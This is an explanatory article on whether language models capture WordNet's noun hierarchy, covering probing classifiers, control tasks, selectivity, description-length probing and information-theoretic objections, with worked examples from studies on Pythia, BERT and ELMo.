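# Probing classifiers and hierarchical clustering as tests of whether language models capture human-defined ontologies

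## Language model representations, WordNet and the question being tested

Probing classifiers and hierarchical clustering are two methods for testing whether a language model has learned an ontology, which is a system of concepts that people have written down with explicit categories and explicit relations between them. A taxonomy is an ontology organized by the relation "is a kind of". Researchers usually test models against the noun taxonomy of WordNet, a hand-built database of English that groups words into concepts and links specific concepts to more general ones.

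A language model's text does not settle whether the model represents concepts in a hierarchy, such as "a dog is a mammal, a mammal is an animal". A model could describe a kennel and correctly answer that a dog is a mammal by using either an ordered set of concepts or many separate associations with the word "dog". Researchers therefore examine the numbers that the model computes as it produces text, and check whether they follow WordNet's categories.

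### The vectors inside a model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are pieces cut by a program called a tokenizer. A common word is usually one token, while a rare one spans several. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector, so a token's vector changes from layer to layer. Researchers call the vector at a given layer the token's representation at that layer. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) examines Gemma 2B, a small Google model with a vocabulary of 256,128 tokens and vectors 2,048 numbers long.

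Older systems, such as word2vec (2013) and GloVe (2014), use static representations, which give each word a single vector. "Board" has the same vector in a sentence about carpentry as in one about a company's directors. In contextual models, such as BERT (2018) and the large language models that followed it, the layers mix in information from the surrounding words, so the two occurrences of "board" get different vectors. This difference matters for any comparison with WordNet, whose units are meanings. Contextual vectors can separate the senses that a static vector blends, but computing one requires choosing a sentence, and a different sentence would give a somewhat different vector.

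At the end of the stack stands the unembedding, a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, write its operation as a dot product:

score of token v = h · w_v

Here h is the vector that leaves the last layer and w_v is the token's row. The better a row lines up with h, the higher the token's score, and the model converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Tokens that fit the same contexts therefore tend to acquire similar rows, which is why researchers treat similarity between rows as a sign of similar meaning. Although the model is contextual, the rows are static representations that stay the same from sentence to sentence, so a study that uses them needs no example sentences. However, a word that is split into several tokens has no row of its own.

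### How WordNet arranges nouns

A group of psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began WordNet in 1985. *Introduction to WordNet* (Miller, Beckwith and colleagues, 1993) describes it as a dictionary based on psychological findings about human memory for words. Its unit is the synset, a set of words that share one sense. For example, {board, plank} is one synset and {board, committee} is another. A synset labels a concept without explaining it, so readers must already know the concept.

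Is-a links connect the noun synsets. If native speakers accept the sentence "An x is a (kind of) y", then x is a hyponym of y, and y is a hypernym of x. The relation is asymmetric. It is also transitive, so if a maple is a tree and a tree is a plant, then a maple is a plant. A hyponym inherits every feature of its hypernym and adds at least one of its own. For example, maples share the features of trees but differ from other trees in features such as leaf shape.

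NLTK's *Sample usage for wordnet*, part of the documentation for a Python language-processing library, includes the entry for "dog". The word belongs to eight synsets, of which seven are nouns, including a frankfurter and a cad, and one is a verb, to chase. The synset for the animal has fourteen ancestors. One path runs through canine, carnivore, placental, mammal, vertebrate and chordate to animal, then through organism, living thing, whole, object and physical entity to entity, the root of all the nouns. The database therefore contains the chain in question, with other synsets between its links. The same synset has a second parent, domestic animal, and in the tree that NLTK prints, this second path rejoins the first at "animal". Dog is two steps from animal by this path and seven through canine.

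The nouns therefore form a graph that is only approximately a tree. Koeva and Hristov (2023), in *Resolving Multiple Hyperonymy*, counted 1,421 noun synsets with more than one hypernym. Nearly all of these have two, and one has five. WordNet's statistics page for version 3.0, *wnstats*, lists 117,659 synsets, of which 82,115 are nouns, so less than 2 percent of noun synsets are exceptions. These include common concepts such as dog and person. Person falls under both organism and causal agent, so everything below it inherits from both.

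A coarser division is more convenient for many experiments. WordNet sorts its synsets into forty-five files by part of speech and topic, and the manual page *lexnames* lists them under names such as noun.animal and noun.artifact. Supersenses, the broad categories that researchers use as labels, come from these files. Nouns have twenty-five topical files, from acts and animals to substances and times, plus a small one for the topmost concepts. According to Miller et al., the topics were chosen after an analysis of which adjectives can combine with which nouns. For example, an animal can be hungry, but a canary can be generous only in metaphor. Supersenses are practical because they have many members. He et al., who tested unembedding rows, still had thirty-five supersenses after requiring at least twenty whole-word tokens in each.

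### Turning the database into test data

Researchers have to match WordNet's synsets to a model's vectors, and each choice in the matching changes what the experiment can show. Nava and Wyart's procedure is a good example because they explain each step. They wanted to compare the is-a hierarchy with the unembedding rows of Gemma 2B and with vectors they computed from word counts in Wikipedia.

They started from WordNet's noun lemmas, or dictionary forms, for which they had those word counts. They put them in lower case and excluded entries with digits, hyphens or more than one word. The last exclusion removes many entries, such as "domestic dog" and "sea turtle". In the 1993 edition of WordNet, such combinations made up 44,100 of the 95,600 word forms. Each remaining lemma then had to match a single token in Gemma's vocabulary. Tokenizers often have several entries for one word, with and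 without a capital letter or a leading space. They preferred the entry with the space, which is the form the word normally takes inside a sentence. This filter removed every word that the tokenizer splits, many of them rare or technical, and left 17,566 lemmas.

Next came ambiguity. For every word and every synset to which it belongs, Nava and Wyart computed a share:

monosemy(word, synset) = count of the word in this sense / count of the word in all its senses

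The counts come with WordNet. The procedure covers only nouns, but the verb "eat" shows the arithmetic. NLTK lists a count of 61 for its first sense, 13 for its second, 4 for another and none for the remaining three. Its score is 61/78, or 0.78, for the first sense and 0.05 for the sense with four uses. For each synset, the procedure keeps the word with the highest score, breaks ties by general frequency, and drops the synset if no word clearly scores highest. This removes rival synonyms and minor senses that have no word of their own. It left 11,735 pairs of one synset and one word, covering about one in seven of WordNet's noun synsets. A remaining word can still have lesser meanings, and its row will carry some trace of them.

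Two further steps reshape the graph. If a synset has several parents, the procedure keeps only the one deepest below the root, breaking ties alphabetically. Dog therefore stays under canine rather than domestic animal. The procedure then removes synsets without an eligible word and attaches their children to the nearest ancestor that has one. If "placental" has no token of its own, for example, carnivore attaches directly to mammal. Because one link in the finished tree can represent several steps in WordNet, distances in the tree differ from those in WordNet.

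For their main test, Nava and Wyart drew small, regular samples from this tree. Each sample starts with a root word and branches in two at each of three levels, giving fifteen words. They stopped at three levels because there were too few deeper samples for reliable results. The selection is severe by this point, and the remaining words are mostly familiar ones with one main meaning. A result about them is therefore weak evidence about the technical vocabulary lower in WordNet.

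Nava and Wyart subtracted the average row of the whole vocabulary from each unembedding row, then rescaled the space so that the rows vary equally in all directions, a step known as whitening. Without whitening, a few directions along which all tokens vary strongly could obscure the differences of interest, though the main findings held either way. As a further check, they gave Gemma and a small Llama model only the name of a concept, such as "Cat" or "Sea Turtle", and took the middle-layer vector of its last token, which also works for names of several tokens.

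A contextual model can't distinguish a word's senses from a bare name, so other studies use sentences already annotated with word senses. Aspillaga, Mendoza and Soto (2021), in *Inspecting the concept knowledge graph encoded by modern language models*, took theirs from the WordNet Gloss Corpus, a collection of WordNet definitions in which words are linked to their synsets. They sampled one sentence for each concept, ran the model on it, kept only the vectors for the first token of the target word, and concatenated them across all layers. For BERT-large this gives 25,600 numbers per word. For static models such as word2vec, they looked up the word's vector. Using definitions may help contextual models, because a typical definition explains a noun by naming its hypernym, so a general word like "plant" will often appear in a position that marks it as general.

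Aspillaga and colleagues assigned 70 percent of the synsets to training and 15 percent each to validation and testing, and they kept all the synonyms of a concept in the same set. If "house" is in the training set, for example, neither "home" nor "residence" may appear in the test set. This guards against lexical leakage, an overlap of words that lets a classifier score well by memorizing words it has seen.

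### Where WordNet is a poor standard

WordNet was built to describe how English speakers organise nouns, and it does this well in many places. But some of its properties make it unreasonable to expect a model, or a person, to match it exactly.

WordNet draws some very fine distinctions between senses. Miller and colleagues list eight senses of the noun "case" among artifacts alone, including a portable bag for small objects, a small portable metal container, and a suitcase. "Book" has eleven noun senses, with separate synsets for the Bible and the Koran. A model that has the same vector for two kinds of case may not have lost any distinction that matters to English speakers.

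At the other end, WordNet has concepts so general that hardly anyone uses them. Miller and colleagues at first left the noun hierarchies separate at the top because they doubted that people could agree on words for anything higher. Version 2.1 added the single root, as *Towards Building a WordNet Noun Ontology* (2006) records. This was part of an effort to make the database stricter, during which its makers also began to separate classes, such as city, from instances, such as a particular city. The path from dog to entity now includes "whole", "object" and "physical entity". Few texts use these words in the sense that WordNet gives them, so a language model has little text from which to learn the categories.

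WordNet mixes scientific and everyday classes in the same chain. It places Shetland pony under equid, odd-toed ungulate and eventually mammal, and Miller and colleagues concede that most of the eleven levels in this chain are technical. WordNet also makes "cat" the parent of both house cat and big cat, while most people use the word to mean the pet. A representation that puts "cat" near "dog" and far from "lion" would therefore count as an error against the hierarchy, even though it fits ordinary usage fairly well. "Tree" has the opposite problem, since it is a useful everyday category that botanists have little use for.

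WordNet's depth is also uneven. The hierarchy can run six or seven levels below artifact, as it does from artifact through wheeled vehicle, motor vehicle and car to roadster, but it usually runs only three or four below person. Four links may therefore separate two closely related animals or two very different occupations, which affects any test that uses the number of links to measure difference in meaning.

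Koeva and Hristov also question whether the links all mean the same thing. They think that when a synset has several parents, only one link expresses a true is-a relation, and the others describe the thing's function, form or distinguishing features. They propose relabelling 431 of these links as "function" alone. Some links are redundant, such as the one from helium directly to chemical element, since helium is also linked to noble gas, which is itself a kind of element. Kaplan and Schubert (2001), in *Measuring and Improving the Quality of World Knowledge Extracted From WordNet*, had already pointed out that WordNet looks like the type hierarchies used in artificial intelligence but was not designed to serve as one.

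People confirm that a robin is a bird faster than they confirm that an ostrich is one, although WordNet's hierarchy links both to "bird" in the same way. Many psychologists took such results as evidence against the idea that human memory is organised by inheritance. Miller and colleagues kept the hierarchy and suggested that reaction times reflect how people use words more than what the words mean. They may be right, but a language model learns from how people use words. If its vector for "ostrich" lies further from "bird" than its vector for "robin" does, the model departs from WordNet in the same direction as people do. A mismatch may therefore reflect a fault in WordNet, and its size means little until someone has checked which words cause it.

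### Four claims that are easy to run together

The statement that a model "has" the concept of a mammal can mean at least four things:

1. The category can be decoded. From the vector for a word, a trained classifier can tell whether the word names a mammal, including words that it did not see in training.
2. The category organises the space. The vectors for mammals lie closer to one another than to other vectors, so that someone who had never heard of mammals could find the group from the arrangement alone.
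3. The relations between categories match the human tree. Dogs fall within mammals and mammals within animals, with the branches roughly where WordNet has them.
4. The model uses the category. Its output depends on it, and a deliberate change to the part of the vector that carries "mammal" changes the output in the way one would predict.

Successful decoding is compatible with almost any overall arrangement of the vectors. A classifier may need only one direction in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, whereas the distance between two vectors depends on all the dimensions. For example, a classifier could easily identify mammals even if words cluster mainly by frequency. The vectors can also form separate clusters for animals and tools with no order inside either cluster, so that they are grouped by category but not arranged in a hierarchy.

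The largest inference is from a model encoding information to the model using it. Aspillaga and colleagues could decode is-a relations from all the models they tried, but they say this information may be a by-product of learning to predict words, and that the models might not rely on it. Nava and Wyart similarly argue that tree-like geometry can come from the statistics of which words occur near each other. A study by He and colleagues measured a gap between information and output in grammar. They took a vector from an early stage in the training of Pythia-1B, an open model, after the words "The keys to the cabinet". The wrong verb "is" scored higher than "are" when they used the unembedding from that stage, but the same vector favoured "are" when they used the unembedding from the end of training. Across many such sentences, a linear classifier could read from the vectors whether the subject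 was singular or plural before the model's own output showed it. This shows that a classifier can succeed on information that the model is not yet expressing. However, the finding concerns early training and a different kind of category, so it does not imply that finished models ignore what they encode about mammals.

### Probing and clustering

*Asking without Telling* (Michael, Botha and Tenney, 2020) divides the methods of this field into predictive and descriptive ones. Probing is the main predictive method. A researcher freezes the model, collects its representations for a set of words, and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict a human label such as "animal" from them. High accuracy on new words is evidence that the category can be decoded from the representations. Probing works for any category with labelled examples, but it can only find categories that the researcher has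 supplied. A powerful probe with plenty of training data may also learn the category largely by itself, in which case its accuracy is weak evidence about the model.

Clustering is a descriptive method that needs no labels. An algorithm groups the vectors by their distances, and hierarchical clustering keeps merging the groups into a tree that researchers can compare with WordNet's. The clusters help show whether categories organise the space, and the shape of the tree helps show whether the relations between categories match. If an "animal" cluster emerges without labels, that is better evidence that the category is prominent in the space than a successful probe would be. However, as Michael and colleagues note, clusters tend to follow whatever dominates the space, often features of the word itself or its sense, and a category that contributes little to the distances may never form a cluster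 even though a probe could find it. They also ask whether models have ontologies of their own. A cluster that fits no synset could be part of such an ontology, a grouping that WordNet's makers had no reason to record, or it could be noise, and researchers cannot tell which from the distances alone.

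## Binary probes for membership of a category

A binary probe predicts the answer to one yes-or-no question about a word, such as whether it names an animal. To test many categories, researchers usually train one probe per category to separate its words from all others. This design, called one-against-the-rest, tests only whether a category is decodable, which is the weakest of the claims about what a model "has".

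### How the probe works

The researcher starts with a frozen model, whose own weights stay fixed throughout the experiment, and collects one vector x for each word. Each word also gets a label y, which is 1 if WordNet places the word in the category and 0 otherwise. The usual probe is logistic regression, which computes

p = sigmoid(w · x + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w holds one weight for each number in x, and b is a single adjustable number. The sigmoid function turns w · x + b into a number between 0 and 1, which researchers read as the probability that the word belongs to the category. The probability is 0.5 where w · x + b is zero. Those points form a plane, or its equivalent in hundreds of dimensions, and the probe classifies each word by which side of the plane its vector is on. The weight vector w, called the probe direction, is perpendicular to that plane.

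Training looks for weights that give a low cross-entropy loss. For one word, the loss is

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Suppose the weighted sum for a word is 2, so that p is 0.88. The loss is 0.13 if the word names an animal and 2.13 if it does not, so a confident mistake adds much more to the loss than a confident correct answer. The training program repeatedly changes w in proportion to (y − p)x, summed over the training words. This moves the probe direction toward the vectors of animals that scored too low and away from the vectors of other words that scored too high. Most researchers also penalise large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit quirks of a few training words. They then test the probe on words left out of training.

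Plain accuracy is a poor score for this test, because most categories are rare. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 test words, or 2 percent, name animals. A probe that always says "no" is right about 9,800 words and scores 98 percent, although it has learned nothing. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on the two classes instead:

balanced accuracy = (share of members accepted + share of non-members rejected) / 2

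The probe that rejects every word is right about none of the animals and all of the other words, so its balanced accuracy is 50 percent, the same as for guessing. A probe that accepts 160 of the 200 animals and wrongly accepts 490 of the 9,800 other words has a plain accuracy of 94.7 percent, lower than the first probe's 98 percent, but a balanced accuracy of 87.5 percent. Even so, about three quarters of the words it accepts are not animals, so a probe with high balanced accuracy may still be unable to produce a clean list of the category's members.

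The same imbalance affects training, where a probe can reach a low loss by giving every word a low probability of belonging to the category. Researchers commonly correct for this by weighting the loss so that the two classes count equally in total. In the example, each animal would count 49 times as much as each non-animal word.

### WordNet categories in the unembedding of Pythia

He and colleagues used this kind of probe to find when WordNet's categories appear in a model during training. They mainly studied Pythia-160M, a small open model with public snapshots from many points in its training. They took 32 snapshots, from the untrained model at step 0 to the finished one at step 143,000, and probed the unembedding rows of each for 35 supersenses. Twenty-three of the supersenses contain nouns, and the others contain verbs, adjectives or adverbs.

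They assigned a word to a supersense only if that supersense covered at least 60 percent of the word's entries in WordNet. They then looked for five written forms of the word: lower case and capitalized, each with and without a leading space, and all capitals. Forms that were single tokens became positive examples, except for the lower-case form without a space, which they excluded to avoid fragments of longer words. Every other token in the vocabulary became a negative, including the excluded form, words from other categories and word fragments. Plurals are not among the five forms, so the plural of an animal's name usually counts as a non-animal. Such labels make the task harder and probably lower the scores a little.

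For each category, they trained the probe on two-thirds of the roughly 50,000 rows and tested it on the remaining third, using the same split at every snapshot. They split the training rows again to choose the strength of the penalty on large weights, so the test rows did not influence that choice.

The median balanced accuracy across the 35 categories rose from 0.499 in the untrained model to 0.874 in the finished one. He and colleagues counted a category as decodable once its score stayed at least 0.55, and at least 0.05 above its score at step 0, for three snapshots in a row. All 35 categories met this standard by step 1000, less than 1 percent of the way through training, and 19 first met it at step 256. In the larger Pythia-1B, the median category became decodable at step 512 and the slowest at step 2000.

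A score of 0.874 is well above chance, but the categories are very rare, averaging about 93 members each among some 16,800 test rows. A probe that correctly classified 87.4 percent of both members and non-members would accept about 81 members and some 2,100 other tokens. It would be unreliable for listing a category's members, but it would still be strong evidence that the rows carry information related to the category.

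The information could be something other than meaning. Frequent words tend to have different rows from rare ones, for example, and a category may contain unusually frequent words. He and colleagues therefore ran three controls on Pythia-160M:

- They trained probes on token metadata alone: frequency, length in characters, the length of the row as a vector, and the kind of token, such as lower-case or with a leading space. Early in training these probes predicted some categories well, but from step 512 onward the median score from the full rows was higher.
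- They replaced each category with random sets of tokens matched to it on the metadata.
- They kept the tokens but shuffled the labels among tokens with similar metadata.

They repeated the matched random sets and the shuffled labels 20 times each per category, and used the 95th percentile of the resulting scores as the threshold. By step 512, 33 of the 35 categories exceeded the threshold for both controls, and by step 1000 all 35 did. In the finished model, the median score was 0.272 above the median threshold. Twenty repetitions are few, but a gap this large is unlikely to depend on the exact percentile.

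None of these controls holds part of speech constant, so a probe could score well by detecting nouns rather than the concept of an animal. If nouns made up a fifth of the vocabulary, a probe that accepted every noun would find all the animals and reject roughly 80 percent of the other tokens. Its balanced accuracy would be about 0.90, even though it could not separate animals from tools. The random sets would not reveal this, because they match animals on length and frequency but can contain verbs. Using only other nouns as negatives would show how much of the score comes from distinguishing animals from the rest of the noun hierarchy.

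He and colleagues did check another weakness, lexical leakage. Their random split of the rows could put "dog" in the training set and "Dog" in the test set, and 37 percent of the positive test tokens had such a variant in training. They therefore repeated the experiment with all variants of a word in the same set. The final median fell from 0.874 to 0.841, and 34 categories instead of 35 became decodable by step 1000. The early rise hardly changed, so the leakage was mild and most of the result holds.

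The exception was the supersense for relations, which stayed at 0.500 at every snapshot. It has only 24 tokens, from 14 words, so its earlier success had come entirely from variants of words that the probe had already seen. They did not rerun the random sets or the shuffled labels with the stricter division, but 34 categories still exceeded the old levels of both from step 1000 onward. For Pythia-1B, they ran the stricter division but none of the three controls, so its scores are weaker evidence.

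### An earlier test with foundational categories

In *Do Transformers Encode a Foundational Ontology?*, Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2022) probed sentence models for more abstract categories. They used classes from DOLCE, a foundational ontology from 2002 whose categories are general enough to apply in any field. They labelled words in the Brown corpus, a collection of English texts of about a million words, using a tool based on links others had made between WordNet's synsets and DOLCE's classes. They kept six classes, including biological objects, cognitive events and information objects, and checked the labels by hand. This gave them 2,760 words, each in its original sentence, with 460 for each class. In one sentence, for example, "ventricle" is labelled as a biological object.

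They tested twelve versions of BERT and of RoBERTa, a 2019 model of similar design. Some versions had received extra training on tasks such as recognising paraphrases. In one experiment, the probe had to choose the right class out of six. Another experiment used a binary task. Unlike in a one-against-the-rest probe, the model received a class name along with the word and its sentence, and the probe had to decide whether that class was correct. Each of the 2,760 items appeared twice, once with its own class and once with a wrong one. In both experiments, the probe received a single vector, averaged over all the input tokens. In a further six-class experiment, it received only the word's vector.

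For each task, they trained linear probes and multilayer perceptrons. A multilayer perceptron passes the vector through a layer of intermediate units before classifying it, so it can learn boundaries that are not flat. They also fine-tuned the models, training the models' own weights on the task. The ranges below cover all the versions tested.

| Task | Chance | Linear probes | Nonlinear probes | Fine-tuned models |
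|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six classes, averaged vector | 0.17 | 0.18–0.44 | 0.28–0.57 | 0.86–0.90 |
| Correct or incorrect class, averaged vector | 0.50 | 0.50–0.63 | 0.58–0.66 | 0.89–0.90 |
| Six classes, vector of the word | 0.17 | 0.27–0.62 | 0.34–0.66 | not tested |

Jullien and colleagues concluded that the models pick up information about foundational categories during their original training. The six-class results support this, since most probes did far better than chance. The fine-tuning results are weaker support, because fine-tuning changes the representations the experiment was meant to test. The fine-tuned models were also trained on 60 percent of the data and the probes on 20 percent, so the gap between them is partly due to the number of examples.

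The scores on the binary task may be weak because the probe had to recognise a match between a class and a word, which is difficult for a linear probe. Suppose the averaged vector were the sum of a part for the class name and a part for the word. The probe's score would then be the sum of one number for the class and one for the word. It would have to be positive for "person" with "baby" and for "object" with "car", and negative for "person" with "car" and for "object" with "baby". But the two correct pairs and the two incorrect pairs contain the same four parts, so their scores have the same total, which can't be both positive and negative. A linear probe can succeed only if the model has already compared the class with the word. A score near 0.6 is therefore weak evidence about whether BERT's vector for "baby" marks it as a person.

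A nonlinear probe could compute the comparison itself, which may be why the nonlinear probes did better on the binary task. If so, their success is partly due to the probes rather than BERT.

### Why a good fit to the training words proves little

Even a linear probe can learn a great deal by itself when it has few examples. Take n words with vectors of d numbers each, and give every word a label of +1 or −1 by tossing a coin. A plane separates the two groups perfectly if the probe can solve

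w · x_i + b = label_i, for every word i

These are n equations with d + 1 unknowns, the d weights and b. If n is at most d + 1 and the points have no special alignment, such as three on one line, the equations have a solution for any labels. For example, a straight line can separate three such points on a sheet of paper by label, however they are labelled. A line cannot always separate four points, such as the corners of a square when opposite corners share a label and adjacent corners differ.

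In a space of 768 dimensions, a plane can separate any labelling of 769 points in general position, and half of all labellings of 1,538. Jullien and colleagues trained their six-class probes on 552 examples with vectors of at least 768 numbers, so a linear probe could have fitted any yes-or-no labelling of them. The dataset that He and colleagues used for training had about 33,500 rows, far too many for a plane to fit labels assigned by coin toss. But their categories are small, and a plane in 768 dimensions can usually separate a few dozen arbitrary points from tens of thousands.

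The held-out test guards against memorised labels. If the labels are random, what the probe learned about the training words is useless for new ones, and its score falls to chance. The protection fails when the test items are not really new, as happened with "dog" and "Dog" in the unembedding. This happens on a larger scale with contextual models, when the same word occurs in different sentences in the training and test sets. A probe can then identify the word from its vector and give it the label it had in training.

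### Control tasks and selectivity

How much a probe can achieve in this way is measurable. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed giving the same probe a second task with the same vectors and the same possible answers, but with meaningless labels. They worked with parts of speech. For every word in the vocabulary, they drew one of 45 tags at random and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word, whatever the sentence. A probe can do well on this control task only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. They defined

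selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested probes on ELMo, a contextual model from 2018. The results for its first contextual layer, in percent, show how much the choice of probe matters:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
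| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe scored a tenth of a point higher than the linear one on the real task, but it could also memorise nearly all the random tags. Its 97.3 percent accuracy is therefore poor evidence about ELMo. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units barely lowered accuracy on the real task, which suggests that most of the original capacity was unnecessary. Training on fewer examples and penalising large weights also raised selectivity. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not reliably raise selectivity.

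The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first contextual layer than on its second (97.2 percent against 96.6), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probe uses this as a shortcut to the part of speech. An untrained network stacked on ELMo's word vectors reached 96.3 percent accuracy, almost the same as the second layer, but its selectivity was only 20.6.

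The control task is easy to apply to WordNet. For an animal probe, a researcher would randomly label 2 percent of the words "yes" and keep each word's label the same in every sentence. However, the control is informative only if words recur across the training and test sets. Its maximum score is the share of test items whose word also appeared in training, plus chance on the rest. If each word has one vector and no word has variants on both sides of the split, even a huge probe would score at chance on random labels. Keeping words apart then largely prevents the memorization that selectivity is used to detect in contextual models. The probe could still rely on a shortcut that new words share with training words, such as frequency or part of speech, which random labels for individual words cannot reveal.

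Jullien and colleagues also reported selectivity. On the six-class task with averaged vectors, the best nonlinear probe had an accuracy of 0.57 and a selectivity of 0.30, so it scored about 0.27 on random labels, where chance is 0.17. On the binary task, both accuracy and selectivity were modest, and selectivity never exceeded 0.14 for nonlinear probes or 0.10 for linear ones.

One objection to selectivity is that control accuracy depends on more than the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that poses the question to the language model as a prompt, without a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48 percent on a control task with random parts of speech, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. Selectivity would rank it worst of the methods compared, although another test in the same paper had shown it to be the most selective. The paper questions the assumption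 that random labels are independent of the representation. The objection has some force, because random labels are easier to memorise when a vector clearly identifies its word. Hewitt and Liang's comparison of layers relies on the same fact. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the representation, and a low value does not show that the representation lacks the category.

### Description length

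Accuracy does not measure how difficult a category was for a probe to learn. A probe that learns a simple rule for identifying animals from fifty examples can score the same as one that learns a complicated rule from fifty thousand. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed measuring this difficulty in bits.

They imagine two people, Alice and Bob, who both have the vectors, while only Alice has the labels. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as short a message as possible. If they share a trained probe that gives probability p(y_i | x_i) to the correct label of item i, the labels cost

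data cost = −Σ log₂ p(y_i | x_i)

This is the cross-entropy loss in bits, summed over the data. A good probe shortens the message by assigning high probabilities to the correct labels. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so the message length must also account for it. Voita and Titov give two ways to calculate this added length.

The variational code charges for the weights directly:

variational code = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β[Σ log₂ p_θ(y_i | x_i)]

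Here α is a distribution over possible weights that Alice and Bob agreed on before seeing the labels, and β is the distribution after training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures in bits how far β has moved from α. The second term is the expected number of bits needed to send the labels when the weights θ are drawn from β. A simple rule needs few weights to be set precisely, so β can stay close to α.

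The online code avoids sending any weights. Alice sends a small first block of t₁ labels with no model, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. She and Bob then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, after which they retrain on everything sent so far:

online code = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_θi(labels of block i + 1 | vectors of block i + 1)

In their experiments, the first block was 0.1 percent of the data, and the amount sent roughly doubled at each step. If the category is easy to learn from a representation, the code is short because the probe predicts well after the first few blocks.

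In the animal example, sending 10,000 yes-or-no labels without a model takes 10,000 bits. But anyone who knows that 2 percent of the labels are "yes" can send them in about 1,410 bits without looking at the vectors, so a code shows that the vectors helped only if it is shorter than that.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a large nonlinear probe. The table compares accuracy (in percent) with variational code length (in thousands of bits). Layer 0 of ELMo contains context-free word vectors.

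| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Code, real labels | Code, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags needed a much longer code. The method also removes units that the probe does not need, leaving 33 to 75 in each hidden layer for real tags and 137 to 481 for random tags. Of ten probe designs tested at layer 0, eight were more accurate on the random tags, but all ten gave a shorter code for the real tags. The ranking of layers 1 and 2 by code length was also consistent, but their ranking by accuracy changed with the random seed.

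The measure depends on the agreed starting distribution or on the training procedure, so a number of bits means little except in comparison with another from the same set-up. The two codes can also disagree. When Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a version whose upper layers had random weights, the codes were shorter for the trained model in nearly all cases. The exception was at layer 2, in a test of whether two phrases refer to the same thing, where the variational code was slightly shorter for the random model (54.3 thousand bits against 56.8 thousand) but the online code was shorter for the trained one.

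### The objection from information theory

All these methods assume that what a probe learns by itself differs from what the representation contains. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected that assumption. They define the aim of probing as estimating mutual information, the amount by which knowing the representation R reduces uncertainty about the label T:

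I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before one sees the vector, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute H(T | R) exactly, but a probe q with cross-entropy H_q(T | R) gives a bound:

I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

The better the probe, the closer the bound comes to the true value. A researcher who wants to know how much information a representation contains should therefore use the most accurate probe available, however complex. On this view, Hewitt and Liang's question rests on a false distinction between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes it.

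The argument also creates a problem for probing. Processing data cannot add information to it, so a model's vectors contain no more information about a label than the input sentence does. If every word in every sentence receives a different vector, which is almost certain, the vectors contain exactly as much information as the sentence. In the animal example, where the labels apply to words, H(T) is about 0.14 bits per word. If each word has a different vector, the vector identifies the word and the word determines the label, so the mutual information is the full 0.14 bits, whether the vectors come from a trained model or are random numbers.

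To get a more useful quantity, Pimentel and colleagues replace the random labels of a control task with a control function c, which removes something from the representation, and measure

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

Their control functions replace the contextual vector with one that depends only on the word, so the gain is the information that context adds. They estimated this gain for BERT in eleven languages. For parts of speech, BERT's vectors gave a higher estimate than the control in only five. For grammatical relations between words, the estimate was higher for BERT in all the languages tested, but by at most 12 percent. The method could show whether a contextual vector helps with the different meanings of "board". It would be no use for supersenses in an unembedding, where each token has only one vector.

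Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, answered in the same terms. They rewrote a probe's cross-entropy as

H_q(T | R) = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q)

where p is the true relation between vectors and labels, and KL(p ‖ q) measures how badly the probe q approximates it. H(T) is fixed, so the loss can be low because the representation is informative or because the probe has learned the relation well. Hewitt and Liang's distinction therefore survives in the mathematics. Zhu and Rudzicz also showed that selectivity, if one computes it from cross-entropy, and gain estimate the mutual information with nearly the same error. In both cases, the error depends on whether the probe fits the real task and the control equally well.

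The experiments support this less strongly than Zhu and Rudzicz suggest. They ranked probes in more than 10,000 settings, once by Hewitt and Liang's selectivity and once by the estimated gain. The rank correlation was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish, where 1 means identical rankings. They call this high agreement because rankings by accuracy and by cross-entropy correlate about as weakly. But these correlations are low enough that a researcher could easily choose a different probe depending on which criterion they used.

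The information-theoretic argument is correct for a perfect probe, which already knows how every vector relates to its label. A test of a learned ontology uses a real probe, which is trained on some of the words and has to extend the category to the rest. With random vectors it will fail, since the vector for "otter" has nothing in common with those for "badger" and "weasel". With a trained model's vectors it may succeed, because training has placed related words in related positions. The two sets of vectors contain the same amount of information about the labels but differ in how easily a simple probe can find and extend the pattern. Pimentel and colleagues themselves say that the field needs a formal definition of ease of extraction, and description length is one attempt to supply it.

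### What a positive or a negative result supports

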